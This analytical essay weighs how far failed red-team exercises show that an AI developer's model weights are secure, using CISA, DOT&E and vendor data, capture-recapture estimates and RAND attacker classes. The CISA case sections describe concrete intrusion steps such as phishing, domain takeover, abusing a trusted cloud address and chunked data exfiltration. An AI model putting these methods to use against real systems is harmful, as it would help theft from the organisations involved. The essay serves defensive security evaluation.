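DOT&E considers a persistent adversary highly likely to get through any perimeter eventually, but most of its exercises and tests last only one or two weeks. It therefore also runs longer operations, in which red teams quietly look for weaknesses and then pass the access they gain to the teams taking part in an exercise. A success rate for those exercises would mix teams that had to break in with teams that started inside. A year earlier, DOT&E wrote that years of assessments supported the assumption that adversaries had already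 breached the department's networks.

In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), DOT&E judged 6 of the 12 military systems assessed in fiscal year 2025 to be survivable, compared with 40 of 132 over the previous nine years. It attributes the 2025 shortfalls mainly to cyber vulnerabilities. The failure rates, 50% in 2025 and about 70% before that, do not measure how often red teams succeeded, because a survivability verdict can also cover physical attack, electronic warfare and chemical or nuclear threats, and a system can fail without anyone having reached a set objective inside it. The figures are also weak evidence that systems have become more survivable. If the true share of survivable systems had stayed at 30%, a group of 12 would still include six or more about one time in eight.

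British financial regulators run a programme called CBEST, in which testers imitate real attackers against the live systems of important financial firms. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) summarises recent test findings. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* quotes the regulators' statement that the findings "continue to highlight gaps in firms' foundational cyber defenses", and highlights weak patching and weak control of user accounts. Banks are among the most closely supervised companies in the world, so this is evidence that basic weaknesses persist even in well-resourced organisations, though finding a weakness does not mean that an attack succeeded.

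### How the figures are skewed

Vendors benefit from alarming numbers. Positive Technologies recommends its own vulnerability-management product in the same report as the 96% figure. A vendor can raise its success rate without inventing any successes, by choosing which tests to count. For its 2019 figures, Positive Technologies included only "the most informative projects". A test in which nothing worked could easily seem uninformative, and leaving out a few such tests would be enough to produce a rate of 100%.

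Published case studies are even less representative. Organisations such as CISA publish exercises for their lessons, and a successful intrusion usually makes a better lesson than a failed one. In all five case studies in Rapid7's 2018 report, the testers got into something they should not have been able to reach, but 72% of the engagements in the report's survey ended without full administrative control. Counting successes in published case studies would therefore give a much higher rate than Rapid7's survey found.

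Penetration testers can also succeed where a red team would have failed. In an ordinary internal test, according to Rapid7, the client typically lets the tester continue after defenders detect them, because avoiding detection isn't the purpose. In 2018–19, the client's ability to detect and respond to intruders was a factor in only about half of the engagements that involved breaking into a network. In about 53% of those, defenders detected the testers after they had got inside. The internal rates of 67% and 76% therefore probably include some tests in which determined defenders would have removed the intruder.

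Other biases make the rates too low. Clients decide what testers may attack, and some leave out the parts they are ashamed of. In Dark Reading's *New Report Shows Pen Testers Usually Win*, Rapid7's research director, Tod Beardsley, describes the temptation to limit a test "so that the testers won't find your dirty laundry". He also says organisations tend not to sign up for tests of their passwords and accounts, which are among the easiest ways in. Limits on staffing and scope also lower the government figures. DOT&E says the Pentagon's red teams are short of staff and have lost many of their most experienced people, and that testers in 2025 sometimes had to leave certain networks alone.

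The mix of clients can raise or lower these success rates. Some of the organisations in these surveys had very weak defences, and Positive Technologies found signs of earlier intrusions by real attackers in 21% of its 2023 projects. Rapid7, however, suspects that companies that order a full red-team exercise are already well defended. Even if red teams are more skilled than penetration testers, they might succeed less often because their targets are harder to breach.

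If many clients are weak, r can be high even if the testers couldn't find a difficult route. Positive Technologies' results allow a rough correction. If a low-skilled attacker could have entered 63% of the companies, then 37% had no easy way in. The testers got into 96% of all the companies, so they must have got into 33 of those 37 percentage points, or about 89%. That rate is still high, but it comes from only about ten companies. Using it instead of 96% reduces the multiplier for a clean report from 25 to about 9.

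Repeated testing probably lowers red teams' success rate further. The company that kept Positive Technologies' testers out had been through several earlier tests and had worked hard to fix the problems they found. DOT&E reports that commands almost always do better at their next assessment. Published surveys mix organisations on their first test with others on their fifth, so the averages probably overstate the next red team's chance of success against a developer that has spent years fixing earlier teams' findings.

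## Why red teams fail and what each reason is worth

Red teams can fail for very different reasons. If a team tries everything it can think of and a working control stops it each time, its failure is good evidence of security. But a team may also find a way in and run out of time to finish the attack, which should leave a reader less confident than before the test.

A deadline or a ban on certain methods limits a red team, but not necessarily a thief. The earlier definition of "secure" covered only what the team could do within those limits, so it is too narrow for judging failures that the limits may have caused. Here, the weights are secure if a thief with the team's skills, but without its deadline or rules, would also fail.

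Suppose a reader thinks a developer has a 30% chance of being secure in this sense. The probabilities below are invented, but anyone who interprets a failed attempt has to assume probabilities of this kind.

| Result of the exercise | Probability if secure | Probability if not secure | Chance of security afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls blocked every route the team tried | 0.50 | 0.05 | 81% |
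| Defenders caught the team | 0.20 | 0.10 | 46% |
| Time ran out with a route open | 0.10 | 0.30 | 12.5% |
| Permitted methods ran out | 0.05 | 0.10 | 18% |
| The team was too weak to get far | 0.15 | 0.15 | 30% |
| The team reached the weights | 0 | 0.30 | 0% |

A reader who hears only that the team failed should raise their estimate from 30% to 38%, the average over the five kinds of failure, weighted by how often each occurs. Learning the cause could move the estimate up to 81% or down to 12.5%.

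Most of these causes appear in CISA's detailed accounts of exercises against five organisations. As published case studies, the accounts can't show how common each cause is.

### Blocked routes

How much a failed intrusion shows depends heavily on how many routes the red team tried. If the weights are secure, controls will usually stop whatever the team tries, but if they are insecure, the team fails only if it never properly tries an open route. Suppose an insecure developer has left one of 20 routes open, and each is equally likely to be the open one. A team that tries five routes will miss it 75% of the time, so five blocked attempts multiply the odds that the weights are secure by only 1.33. Blocked attempts on 19 routes multiply those odds by 20.

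In two of CISA's exercises, the first route failed and another gave the team control of the whole domain. At the federal organisation described earlier, the team could get from the web server only to other servers running the Solaris operating system, because it had no passwords for the Windows network. It then got into the Windows network by phishing and found several service accounts (accounts that programs use) with weak passwords. CISA thinks an attacker could probably have continued from the Solaris servers by patiently guessing passwords or using credentials stolen elsewhere. The team later showed that, with Windows credentials, it could cross between the two networks without anyone noticing.

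If the client had confined the test to the web server, the team would have had to report that it held the Solaris servers for months and never got into the Windows network. A reader of that accurate report might have concluded that a strong barrier separated the two networks, when the team had lacked only a password.

At the critical infrastructure organisation, a security control stopped the team's phishing payloads. According to CISA, the organisation's software raised an alert about this, but the defenders neither read it nor acted on it. The team then found a web shell, a small program that runs commands for whoever can reach it, on one of the organisation's web servers.

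The web shell probably came from a participant in a programme that invited outsiders to report flaws. The organisation's security staff had set up the programme after they warned management about outdated software on the server and management accepted the risk. The participant broke in through the outdated software. The organisation responded by installing a firewall, but set it only to monitor traffic, and never noticed the web shell.

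The team was lucky to find a web shell left by an earlier tester, which few thieves can count on, but it would probably have got in anyway. The outdated software also had a publicly known flaw, and CISA judged that the two together made entry easy.

The same team's failure to reach the operational technology network is better evidence of security. The team took over workstations that administrators used on several sensitive networks, then waited for weeks for someone to connect one of them to a network the team couldn't reach. As far as the team could tell, nobody did. The organisation's insiders also gave the team four network ranges to attack. It got into three, but found no path from them to the fourth, which contained the operational technology. It later used credentials from an employee's files to open a monitoring screen for that equipment, but ran out of time to take this further.

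The team made these attempts while it controlled nearly every Windows machine in the organisation, which is a better position than most thieves would reach. But CISA says the team lacked knowledge of the organisation's industrial devices, and the deadline cut short its last attempt, so a specialist with another month might have done better.

### Running out of time

In 2022, CISA's red team spent three months attacking a large organisation with sites across the United States. The organisation regularly tested its security and fixed the weaknesses it found. The team searched more than three million of the organisation's internet addresses and found nothing easy to exploit, so it turned to phishing. It wrote to seven employees, built rapport with some of them and invited them to an online meeting. Two downloaded and ran a malicious file from the meeting page.

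The team sent a second round of phishing emails to ordinary employees whose accounts had administrator rights on a particular server. One employee fell for it, and the team used the server to take over the Windows domain. The insiders who managed the exercise then told the team to get into two specially protected systems, but it reached neither.

To reach the first system, the team identified one of its administrators and used the organisation's own device-management software to take control of that person's workstation. The workstation had a live connection to a gateway to that system, but the team couldn't use the connection directly. Documents on the workstation listed a block of cloud addresses that the organisation trusted. The team rented an address in that block from the cloud provider and confirmed that the workstation could connect to it. The team intended to tunnel back through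 this link and use the administrator's open connection, but the phase ended first.

To reach the second system, the team took over two more workstations. One user had apparently typed passwords into the wrong place, where the computer saved them, but the team couldn't log in with them, for unknown reasons. The team then tried passwords from the other workstation, but the system required a one-time code that the team didn't have. The phase ended before the team could try to get around this requirement.

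The team did not reach the sensitive systems in either attempt. The attempt on the second system is some evidence of security, because a control worked, although the team never got to test how well. The attempt on the first is evidence against its security, because the team was inside an administrator's workstation, unnoticed, with a plan that CISA calls viable.

The 12.5% in the table is the probability that a developer is secure after a red team reports "time ran out with a route open." Suppose the probability of that report is 0.1 if the developer is secure and 0.3 if it is not. Of 1,000 developers with a 30% prior probability of being secure, 300 are secure and 700 are not. Teams would make this report about 30 of the secure developers and 210 of the others, so 30 of the 240, or 12.5%, would be secure. The developer can truthfully announce that an expert team failed, but a reader who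 knows the details should lower their confidence that the developer is secure from 30% to 12.5%.

A secure target can also produce this report, because a route that looks open may have a control further along. On the second system, for example, the team had a connection and a set of likely passwords, and then met a prompt for a code. Testers may also overrate a plan they never had to carry out. If they often do, the 0.1 is too low. Raising it to 0.2 gives a posterior of 22%, still below the prior. The report stops lowering confidence only if secure targets produce it as often as insecure ones.

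The result means something different if the team ran out of time without making any progress. If it spent its last month trying new ideas that all failed, the result is close to a set of blocked routes, and its value likewise depends on how much the team tried. If the team was still working through its first ideas when the test ended, it tested very little.

### Getting caught

In August 2026, CISA published the results of two exercises it had run at the same time, using similar techniques, against a government organisation and a water utility. At the utility, three employees clicked on a malicious link. Starks (2026) reports in *Water sector passes, government sector fails* that security staff isolated the employees' computers in 2, 10 and 20 minutes.

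If the exercise had stopped there, the testers could have truthfully reported that they reached nothing of value and that the utility contained every intrusion within 20 minutes.

But the exercise continued from an assumed breach. According to the security news site The Hacker News (*CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing*, 2026), insiders at the utility ran the team's program on an ordinary computer to recreate the access the team would have had if nobody had noticed the phishing. According to Paganini (*CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, 2026), the team then found an unencrypted password in a file on a server that distributes software. The password was for an account with powerful rights over a domain controller, one of the servers that check logins. The team used the account to copy the key that protects the domain's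 login tickets, which let it impersonate any user.

The team then moved into the utility's cloud services. It reactivated a disabled account and used an application the account owned to gain access to every employee's mailbox, with permission to read and send email. It also reached a gateway to the utility's control equipment. The gateway had no outbound internet connection, so the team couldn't control its program there, and the security staff isolated the machine. The team never entered the control systems.

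A report that ended at containment would have given evidence of how the utility responded to phishing, but almost none about the rest of its network, which the team had not yet seen. According to Starks's headline, the water sector passed the test, while according to Paganini's, both organisations were fully compromised. Both headlines are defensible, since the first describes how staff responded to the intrusion and the second describes what the team did once it had a foothold.

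The utility has a good claim to credit, because insiders gave the team a foothold that a thief would have had to gain and keep. If the security staff remove every intruder within 20 minutes, a thief can make little use of a password stored in a file deeper in the network. Judging only the barriers to entry would underrate any organisation that relies on detection.

The team's activity at the government organisation also set off alerts, but analysts overwhelmed by false alarms didn't act on them, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results* (2026). The Hacker News reports that when one real alert got their attention, they couldn't find out who owned the server and dismissed the alert. The team also read the security staff's email to check whether they suspected anything. Similar techniques went unnoticed at the government organisation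 and failed within minutes at the utility, so the utility probably didn't succeed just because the team was clumsy, although comparing two organisations isn't a controlled experiment.

How much credit the catch deserves depends on whether staff could repeat it against a quieter intruder. Three catches out of three is a small sample, since staff who caught only 37% of such intrusions would still catch three in a row about one time in twenty. The three also came from a single campaign, so a defence that recognised one payload had a good chance of recognising the others. A thief can also keep trying. If staff catch nine attempts in ten, and each attempt is independent, they will catch ten in a row only 35% of the time.

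Some kinds of detection are more likely than others to work against a new attacker. *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), by WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, attributes the result to staff who knew what normal activity looked like and had the authority to act quickly. Knowing what is normal should help against unfamiliar tools. In the cloud, however, the utility recognised one of the team's tools by the name it sends with its requests, as Paganini notes. An attacker can change that name. The utility also noticed an unusual volume of requests, which an attacker could avoid by working more slowly. Both detections came after the team already had access.

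The federal organisation's defenders were used to catching internal red teams that worked in particular ways, and CISA found that a new attacker with new techniques "sidestepped nearly all detections". One of the defenders' rules looked for files called bloodhound.zip, after a well-known attack tool. When they did identify one of the programs CISA's team was using, they wrote rules that found several similar ones but missed all six of the other systems the team was using to control machines. If a developer's defenders have faced the same in-house team for years, catching it again is weak evidence that they would catch an unfamiliar attacker.

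Catching a red team is also weaker evidence of security if the defenders were tipped off. The defenders at the critical infrastructure organisation began their hunt only after CISA officially told them about the flaw in the web server. They then did some good work, such as noticing that someone was using a powerful key at unusual times and for unusually long sessions, but they missed the team's activity on the Windows side. Removing the team from one important server would have meant shutting it down and disrupting hundreds of systems. A developer whose defenders spot a thief on a machine that serves its customers might face a similar choice.

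CISA measures detection separately from whether the team reaches its target. After the quiet phase of an exercise, the testers deliberately do things that defenders should notice and record who responds. In the 2022 exercise, they staged 13 such events, including creating new administrator accounts and sending a gigabyte of mock sensitive data out of the network. CISA reports that the organisation did not react to ten of them, including the data transfer. So the organisation's ability to notice an intruder did not help keep the team out of the protected systems.

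The infrastructure organisation did better on the same test. Something, probably a proxy server that filters outgoing traffic, blocked the team's first attempt to send out a gigabyte of data. The second attempt succeeded because the team split the data into 100-megabyte blocks. Hours later, the defenders cut off the machine the team was using. That was too late to protect the gigabyte, but a terabyte of model weights would take 10,000 such blocks, so a response within hours might stop a thief before they had copied the whole file.

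### Running out of permitted methods or skill

Phishing gave CISA's teams their first access to the Windows network at four of the five organisations. Of those four, only the water utility quickly removed the team. If the client in 2022 had banned phishing, the testers might well have searched three million addresses, found no easy way in and delivered a clean report, even though two of the seven employees they approached were willing to run a stranger's file.

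Running out of permitted methods can lower confidence, because the testers may be able to name the forbidden step they would have tried next. The probability in the table falls from 30% to 18% on the assumption that they usually can. If they had no promising step in mind, permitted or forbidden, the failure should count in the developer's favour.

Some limits on red teams come from who owns the systems. CISA's team went on from the federal organisation's domain to attack two partner organisations. It cracked a password at the first partner but couldn't use it to move onto that partner's machines. The same password helped it find a weak administrator account at the second, where it did get onto a machine. CISA says ordinary assessments rarely test such paths, partly because of legal agreements and network ownership, although the paths remain valuable to skilled attackers. Ownership could also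 limit tests of an AI developer that keeps its weights on another company's machines. If the cloud provider hasn't agreed to the test, the team can't try routes through the provider's systems, even though a thief could.

A weak team would fail whether or not the weights were secure, so its failure shouldn't change our estimate of their security. A weak team can be hard to tell from a strong one that met good defences, since both may achieve nothing. How far the team got helps to distinguish them. In 2022, CISA's testers had already taken over the domain when the login prompt stopped them, so general incompetence can't explain the result. If a team reports no foothold, no passwords and no serious flaws after 12 weeks, either the developer is exceptionally well defended or the team did a poor job. The published success rates suggest taking the second possibility seriously.

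A red team can also fail because it lacks the skills for a later part of the attack. The testers who took over the infrastructure organisation's Windows domain in two weeks knew much less about its industrial equipment. Similarly, a team could be good at reaching a developer's administrators but know little about the specialised systems that store and run the model. An AI tool that carries out part of the attack may not use its full ability, so anyone who treats its failure as evidence of security should check whether it did.

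## What one team misses and what further clean reports add

A red team may fail because it overlooked an open route. The obvious way to check is to hire a second team. If teams miss routes by chance, a second clean report is strong new evidence, because two teams are unlikely to miss the same route. The second report adds much less if teams miss routes for a shared reason, such as relying on the same tools.

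### Ten testers on one network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), ten security professionals attacked the same live network, which had about 8,000 machines and belonged to the computer science department of a large research university. Each tester had a student-level account and spent about ten hours on the attack. The university's IT staff knew about the test and allowed actions they would normally have blocked.

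Together the ten testers found 49 distinct flaws. Each found between 3 and 13, and the average was 6.9, or 14% of the 49. The average share of all the flaws that exist must be lower, since the ten surely missed some. Most of the testers found the same two: a server-management device that still had its factory password, and a remote-control device that let anyone operate a Windows computer. But about 40 of the 49 flaws appear on only one tester's list, judging by the titles in the study's appendix.

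All ten testers found at least one critical flaw that gave them high-level control of a machine, so the flaws they missed don't mean they would usually have failed at a red team's task. On a network with many ways in, a tester can miss 86% of the flaws and still get in.

The misses matter more if the owner has closed nearly every way in. Suppose only one flaw is left, and it is as hard to find as those that one tester in ten found. If each tester has a 10% chance of finding it, ten testers will all miss it 35% of the time. (A tester with nothing else to report would have more time to look, and a red team with 12 weeks would have far more, so the real chance of a miss should be lower.)

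Researchers can measure misses more directly when they know where the flaws are. In an experiment reported in *Less is More* (2022), about 150 developers reviewed code that contained two vulnerabilities. 37% found one, 53% found the other, and almost 40% found neither. Reviewers told to focus on security were eight times more likely to find a vulnerability. One reviewer without that instruction admitted looking at the code's structure and readability instead. A red team always knows it is looking for a way in, but a client can still steer it towards one part of the company and away from another.

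In an older experiment, 30 web developers reviewed a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None of them found all seven, and the more experienced reviewers weren't necessarily more accurate. Reviewers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so a long list of findings doesn't prove that the search was careful.

### Estimating what two testers both missed

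The overlap between two testers' findings is evidence of how much both missed. Ecologists use the same idea, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some, mark them and release them, then catch a second sample and check what share of it is marked. Software engineers have used the method since 1992 to estimate how many faults remain after an inspection, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004).

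*A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method* (Briand, El Emam and Freimut, 1998) gives the basic formula. If one inspector finds n₁ defects, another finds n₂, and m defects appear on both lists, the estimated total is n₁ × n₂ / m. The second inspector found m of the first inspector's n₁ defects, which suggests a detection rate of m/n₁ across all defects. Dividing n₂ by that rate gives the estimated total.

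For example, suppose two red teams each report 20 flaws. If 16 are on both lists, the estimated total is 25. The teams have found 24 between them, so they have probably missed about one. If only four are on both lists, the estimate is 100, and they have missed about 64.

The university experiment shows how far off such an estimate can be. Its second and fifth testers found eight and seven flaws, with three in common, so the formula estimates a total of about 19. Those two testers had found 12 flaws between them, and the other eight testers found 37 more, for a total of 49. The two testers with the longest lists found 13 flaws each and apparently had none in common, so the formula would divide by zero and give no estimate.

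The estimate of 19 is too low because the formula assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. Two of the three shared flaws were the ones that most of the testers found, and easy flaws inflate the overlap. Without them, the two testers found six and five flaws, with one in common, which gives an estimate of 30. Adding the two easy flaws back makes 32, still well short of 49.

Software inspections have the same problem. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, say that capture-recapture underestimates the number of remaining faults because software doesn't fully meet its assumptions. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* concludes that no version of the method is accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. Few developers will have four red-team reports to compare.

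More elaborate versions of capture-recapture allow for some flaws being harder to find than others. Briand and colleagues recommend two of these, the jackknife and Chao's estimator, but warn that capture-recapture occasionally produces estimates that are far too high or far too low. For the ten testers at the university, the simplest jackknife gives a total of about 85 flaws and Chao's estimator gives roughly 200. Both estimates imply that many flaws remained, but they differ by a factor of more than two.

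The Good-Turing estimator, used in fuzzing, estimates the probability that the next finding will be new as the share of findings that occurred only once. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) tests this estimate on simulated bugs, where the true probability is known, and finds it slightly too high on average at every sample size. The university's testers made 69 valid findings, about 40 of them unique to one person, so nearly 60% of the findings from a similar eleventh tester might have been new.

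All these methods can fail badly when the searchers miss things for the same reason. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used capture-recapture to count AI agents' actions that were missing from the logs. Theodoro replayed recorded agent sessions, captured them in two sets of logs, and cut off both sets at the same moment, so both missed the same stretch of activity. The logs agreed well outside that stretch, so they looked nearly complete. The 95% interval for the number of actions contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs, and nothing in the output showed that the estimate had failed. When Theodoro instead compared the logs with a different kind of record, the system's final state, the same formula succeeded in 250 of the 277 runs.

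The overlap between two red-team reports is therefore better at showing that many flaws remain than that few do. If the teams list mostly different flaws, many more probably remain. Nearly identical lists could mean that the teams found nearly everything, or that they looked in the same places. Even a good estimate based on the overlap would count only the flaws that teams of this kind can find, and it wouldn't show whether any of them leads to the weights.

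### Counting clean reports

A developer could also ignore the lists of flaws and count only the failed attempts. Three teams tried to reach the weights, and none succeeded. Surgeons face a similar problem when they have performed an operation many times without a particular complication. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the "rule of three", which Hanley and Lippman-Hand had discussed in 1983. If an event hasn't happened in n trials, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. After 300 operations without a death, for example, the risk of death could still be as high as 1%.

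The rule follows from the chance of seeing no events in n independent trials, which is (1 − p)^n if the event has probability p in each trial. The upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. For large n, that value is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

Eypasch and colleagues give the rule for more than 30 trials, so three clean reports need the exact calculation. It gives an upper limit of 63% on the team's success rate, since a team that succeeds 63% of the time will fail three times in a row about one time in twenty. To bring the limit below 10%, a developer would need 29 clean reports.

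The rule also uses only the count. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, recommend including whatever else is known, partly because priors meant to express ignorance give conflicting results. After three failures, a prior that treats every success rate as equally likely gives a fourth team a 20% chance of success. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives it 12.5%. Anyone reading red-team reports should have something better to base a prior on, such as the team's record at similar companies.

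A more serious problem is that the rule assumes independent trials. Each operation has a new patient, but every red team attacks the same company, which either has a route to its weights or doesn't. If the first team missed the route because of a tool that every team uses, the next 28 teams will miss it too, and their reports will add almost nothing to the first.

### When every team misses the same route

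The university experiment included one flaw that all ten professionals missed for the same reason. Six of them had broken into a server-management device with a modern web interface. An older device had the same vulnerability, but its encryption was so outdated that modern browsers refused to load the page, and the testers gave up. Lin and colleagues also had their own AI system, ARTEMIS, attack the network. ARTEMIS worked from a command line instead of a browser, set its tool to ignore the certificate problem and got in. If each professional had independently had a 60% chance of finding the flaw in the older device, the chance of all ten missing it would have been about 1 in 10,000.

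A small change to the earlier calculation allows for shared blind spots. Let b be the chance that every team misses the open route for the same reason, and let d be each team's detection chance when they have no such blind spot. If a route exists, the probability of n clean reports is

b + (1 − b)(1 − d)^n

The first term covers the case with the blind spot, in which every report is clean however many teams try. The second term covers the remaining cases, in which each team has an independent chance of missing the route. If the weights are secure, every report is clean, so the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by this expression.

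Suppose b is 0.15 and d is 0.7. A single team then misses an open route 40.5% of the time, 15% because of the blind spot and 25.5% by chance. The table compares such teams with teams that also miss it 40.5% of the time, but independently. The last two columns start from a 30% probability that the weights are secure.

| Clean reports | Likelihood ratio, shared blind spot | Likelihood ratio, independent | Chance of security, shared blind spot | Chance of security, independent |
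|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 51% | 51% |
| 2 | 4.4 | 6.1 | 65% | 72% |
| 3 | 5.8 | 15 | 71% | 87% |
| 5 | 6.6 | 92 | 74% | 98% |
| 10 | 6.7 | 8,400 | 74% | over 99.9% |

The first clean report provides the same evidence whether the teams are independent or share a blind spot. By the third, treating them as independent overstates the evidence by a factor of about 2.6. With a shared blind spot, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1/b, or about 6.7, however many clean reports follow, so a reader who starts at 30% confidence cannot get above 74%.

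The ceiling depends heavily on b, and the 15% is invented. The ceiling would be 20 if b were 5%, and 3.3 if b were 30%. Like d, b is hard to measure, because a miss is discovered only when someone else finds the route.

A large b is more likely when a company has few open routes left. A blind spot causes a red team to fail only if it hides every open route, which is unlikely at a company with dozens of them. A developer that has spent years closing the routes that earlier teams found may have only one or two left, and these will tend to be ones that red teams don't look for. Repeated clean reports are therefore least informative at well-defended companies, which are also the most likely to receive them.

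Each further clean report also makes the blind spot a more likely explanation for a miss. In the example, if a route exists despite one clean report, there is a 37% chance that the blind spot explains the miss. After three clean reports, that chance is 87%.

### Eighty evaluations and five million test runs

Many people protect their online accounts with a small hardware key such as the YubiKey 5. The key signs login requests with a secret number that its chip is supposed to keep secret. In 2024, the security laboratory NinjaLab showed how to extract that number with an attack it named EUCLEAK. One step of the signing calculation took a variable amount of time, which leaked information about the number. An attacker with physical access to the chip could detect this leak from the chip's electromagnetic emissions. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) explains that an attacker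 who had the number could clone the key.

The flaw was in a software library written by Infineon, the chip's manufacturer. According to NinjaLab, the flaw went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels of Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying security products. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that some products that Germany's cybersecurity agency had certified also had the flaw and needed new software and a new certificate.

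If each of the 80 evaluations had had an independent 10% chance of catching the flaw, the chance that all of them would miss it would have been about 1 in 4,600. So either each evaluation had a very small chance of catching it, or they missed it for a shared reason. A shared reason is plausible because many of the products used the same library. If the evaluators of later products trusted the library because it had already passed, far fewer than 80 of the evaluations may have actually examined it.

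The rule of three would have put the chance that the next evaluation found the flaw at no more than 3.75%. That may well have been right, but it didn't show what NinjaLab could do. NinjaLab found a more open device with a similar Infineon chip, used it to learn how the library worked, and then carried out the attack on a YubiKey.

The second case involves far more tests. FFmpeg is a program that reads and writes video, and many online services use it. In April 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that an Anthropic model had found a vulnerability in FFmpeg dating from 2010, which every fuzzer and human reviewer since then had missed. Anthropic adds that automated tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the problem.

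This is because the line fails only under one very unusual condition. FFmpeg divides each frame of video into numbered slices and keeps a table of which slice each part of the frame belongs to, where 65,535 means "no slice". Ordinary video has a handful of slices per frame, so no slice gets that number. But an attacker can build a frame with 65,536 slices, so that one of them is numbered 65,535. FFmpeg then treats an empty position as part of that slice, writes data outside the memory it should use and crashes.

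Running the line five million times therefore did not test for this flaw five million times. The rule of three would put the chance that the next automated run exposed the flaw below one in a million, but that gives little assurance against an attacker who deliberately builds the frame that triggers it.

Neither case shows how large b is for red teams. Both are well known because someone eventually found the flaw, and nobody writes about the components that passed 80 evaluations and were sound. Each case also involves a flaw in a single component, not a complete route into a company. The YubiKey attack requires getting hold of the key, and Carlini and colleagues think the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to turn into a working attack. But the two cases show that b isn't zero, even after far more testing than any AI developer will pay red teams to do.

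### Choosing the next team

After three clean reports in the earlier example, a fourth from a similar team would multiply the odds of security by only 1.1. A less skilled team would add more if it didn't share the others' blind spot. Suppose it has a 50% chance of finding an open route, regardless of why the others missed it. Its failure would double the odds and raise the combined likelihood ratio from 5.8 to 11.6, higher than any number of similar teams could raise it.

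ARTEMIS, an AI system, shows that a different kind of tester can find different flaws. The better of its two versions made nine valid findings and placed second overall in a field of ten professionals and several AI systems. At least four of the nine, including a file server that was hosting malware, are not on any of the professionals' lists. Eight of the ten professionals took over the Windows computers through the remote-control device, but neither version of ARTEMIS found a way to do so because it struggled with graphical interfaces.

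Lin and colleagues then gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed. It found each at least once, which suggests that it had missed them mostly because it didn't look for them, not because it lacked the skill to exploit them. These results come from 2025 models, and newer ones may have closed some of the gaps.

Repeating a search with the same AI model helps catch bugs that earlier runs missed by chance. Carlini and colleagues ran their model about a thousand times on the operating system OpenBSD, for under $20,000 in total. One run that cost less than $50 found a 27-year-old flaw, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. They told each copy of the model to focus on a different file so that the runs wouldn't keep finding the same bugs.

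Repeating an audit with the same model won't reveal flaws that the model always misses. In *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Claude models wrote a system's specifications and then audited them repeatedly until the ninth round found nothing wrong. Because the writer and the auditor could share blind spots, the paper treats that result only as evidence that the specifications were consistent as judged by one family of models. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare argues for switching between models for a similar reason, because one model tends to examine the same code in the same way each time.

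The most important blind spot for human teams may come from the contract. If every exercise forbids testers from approaching the developer's cloud provider, b is 1 for any route through that provider, however skilled the team. Changing that rule for the next exercise could add more evidence than repeating the exercise under the old rule with the best team available.

The developer must also decide whether to show the next team the earlier reports. A team that has read them won't waste weeks on routes that others found blocked, but it may also skip a route that an earlier team called blocked and had only given up on, as the professionals did when their browsers refused to load a page. The developer could hold the reports back for the first few weeks, so the team first tries routes without relying on them, and then hand them over.

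## How a real attacker's effort compares with the red team's

A thief can keep trying for years after a red team's contract would have ended, spend far more, and use methods that no client would permit. How well a red team's failure to break in predicts that a thief would also fail therefore depends on how their effort and methods compare.

### Five classes of attacker

In 2024, RAND defined five classes of attacker, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), by the people, time and money behind a single operation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report on protecting developers' research ideas, reprints the definitions unchanged. The last column below multiplies people by time, taking "several days" as three days, "several weeks" as five weeks, "several months" as three months and "years" as three years.

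| Class | People | Time | Budget up to | Who can do this | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | 0.01 |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Many individual professional hackers | 0.1 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies | 2.5 |
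| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups | 100 |
| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top priorities | 3,000 |

Four testers working for the 12 weeks the European rules require would put in 48 person-weeks, or about one person-year. That is ten times OC2's effort, less than half of OC3's and 1% of OC4's. If each tester cost $2,000 a day, the exercise would cost $480,000, about half of OC3's budget. One tester working for two weeks, the average length of Rapid7's contracts in 2018–19, would put in more effort than OC1 but less than OC2.

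OC3 also includes malicious insiders. A senior researcher who wants to steal the weights may have no budget and little hacking skill, but already has access. RAND grouped insiders with criminal gangs because defending against either takes a similar investment. A red team that starts outside the company can match a gang's effort without testing what such an insider could do.

The budgets understate what states can do. For example, RAND says a way to exploit a flaw in the Chrome browser might cost $500,000 to buy or develop. A state that already has one can reuse it for much less, so an intelligence service can do more with $10 million than a newcomer can. RAND also estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. A state could therefore assign 100 people to attack an AI developer without making that developer one of its top priorities.

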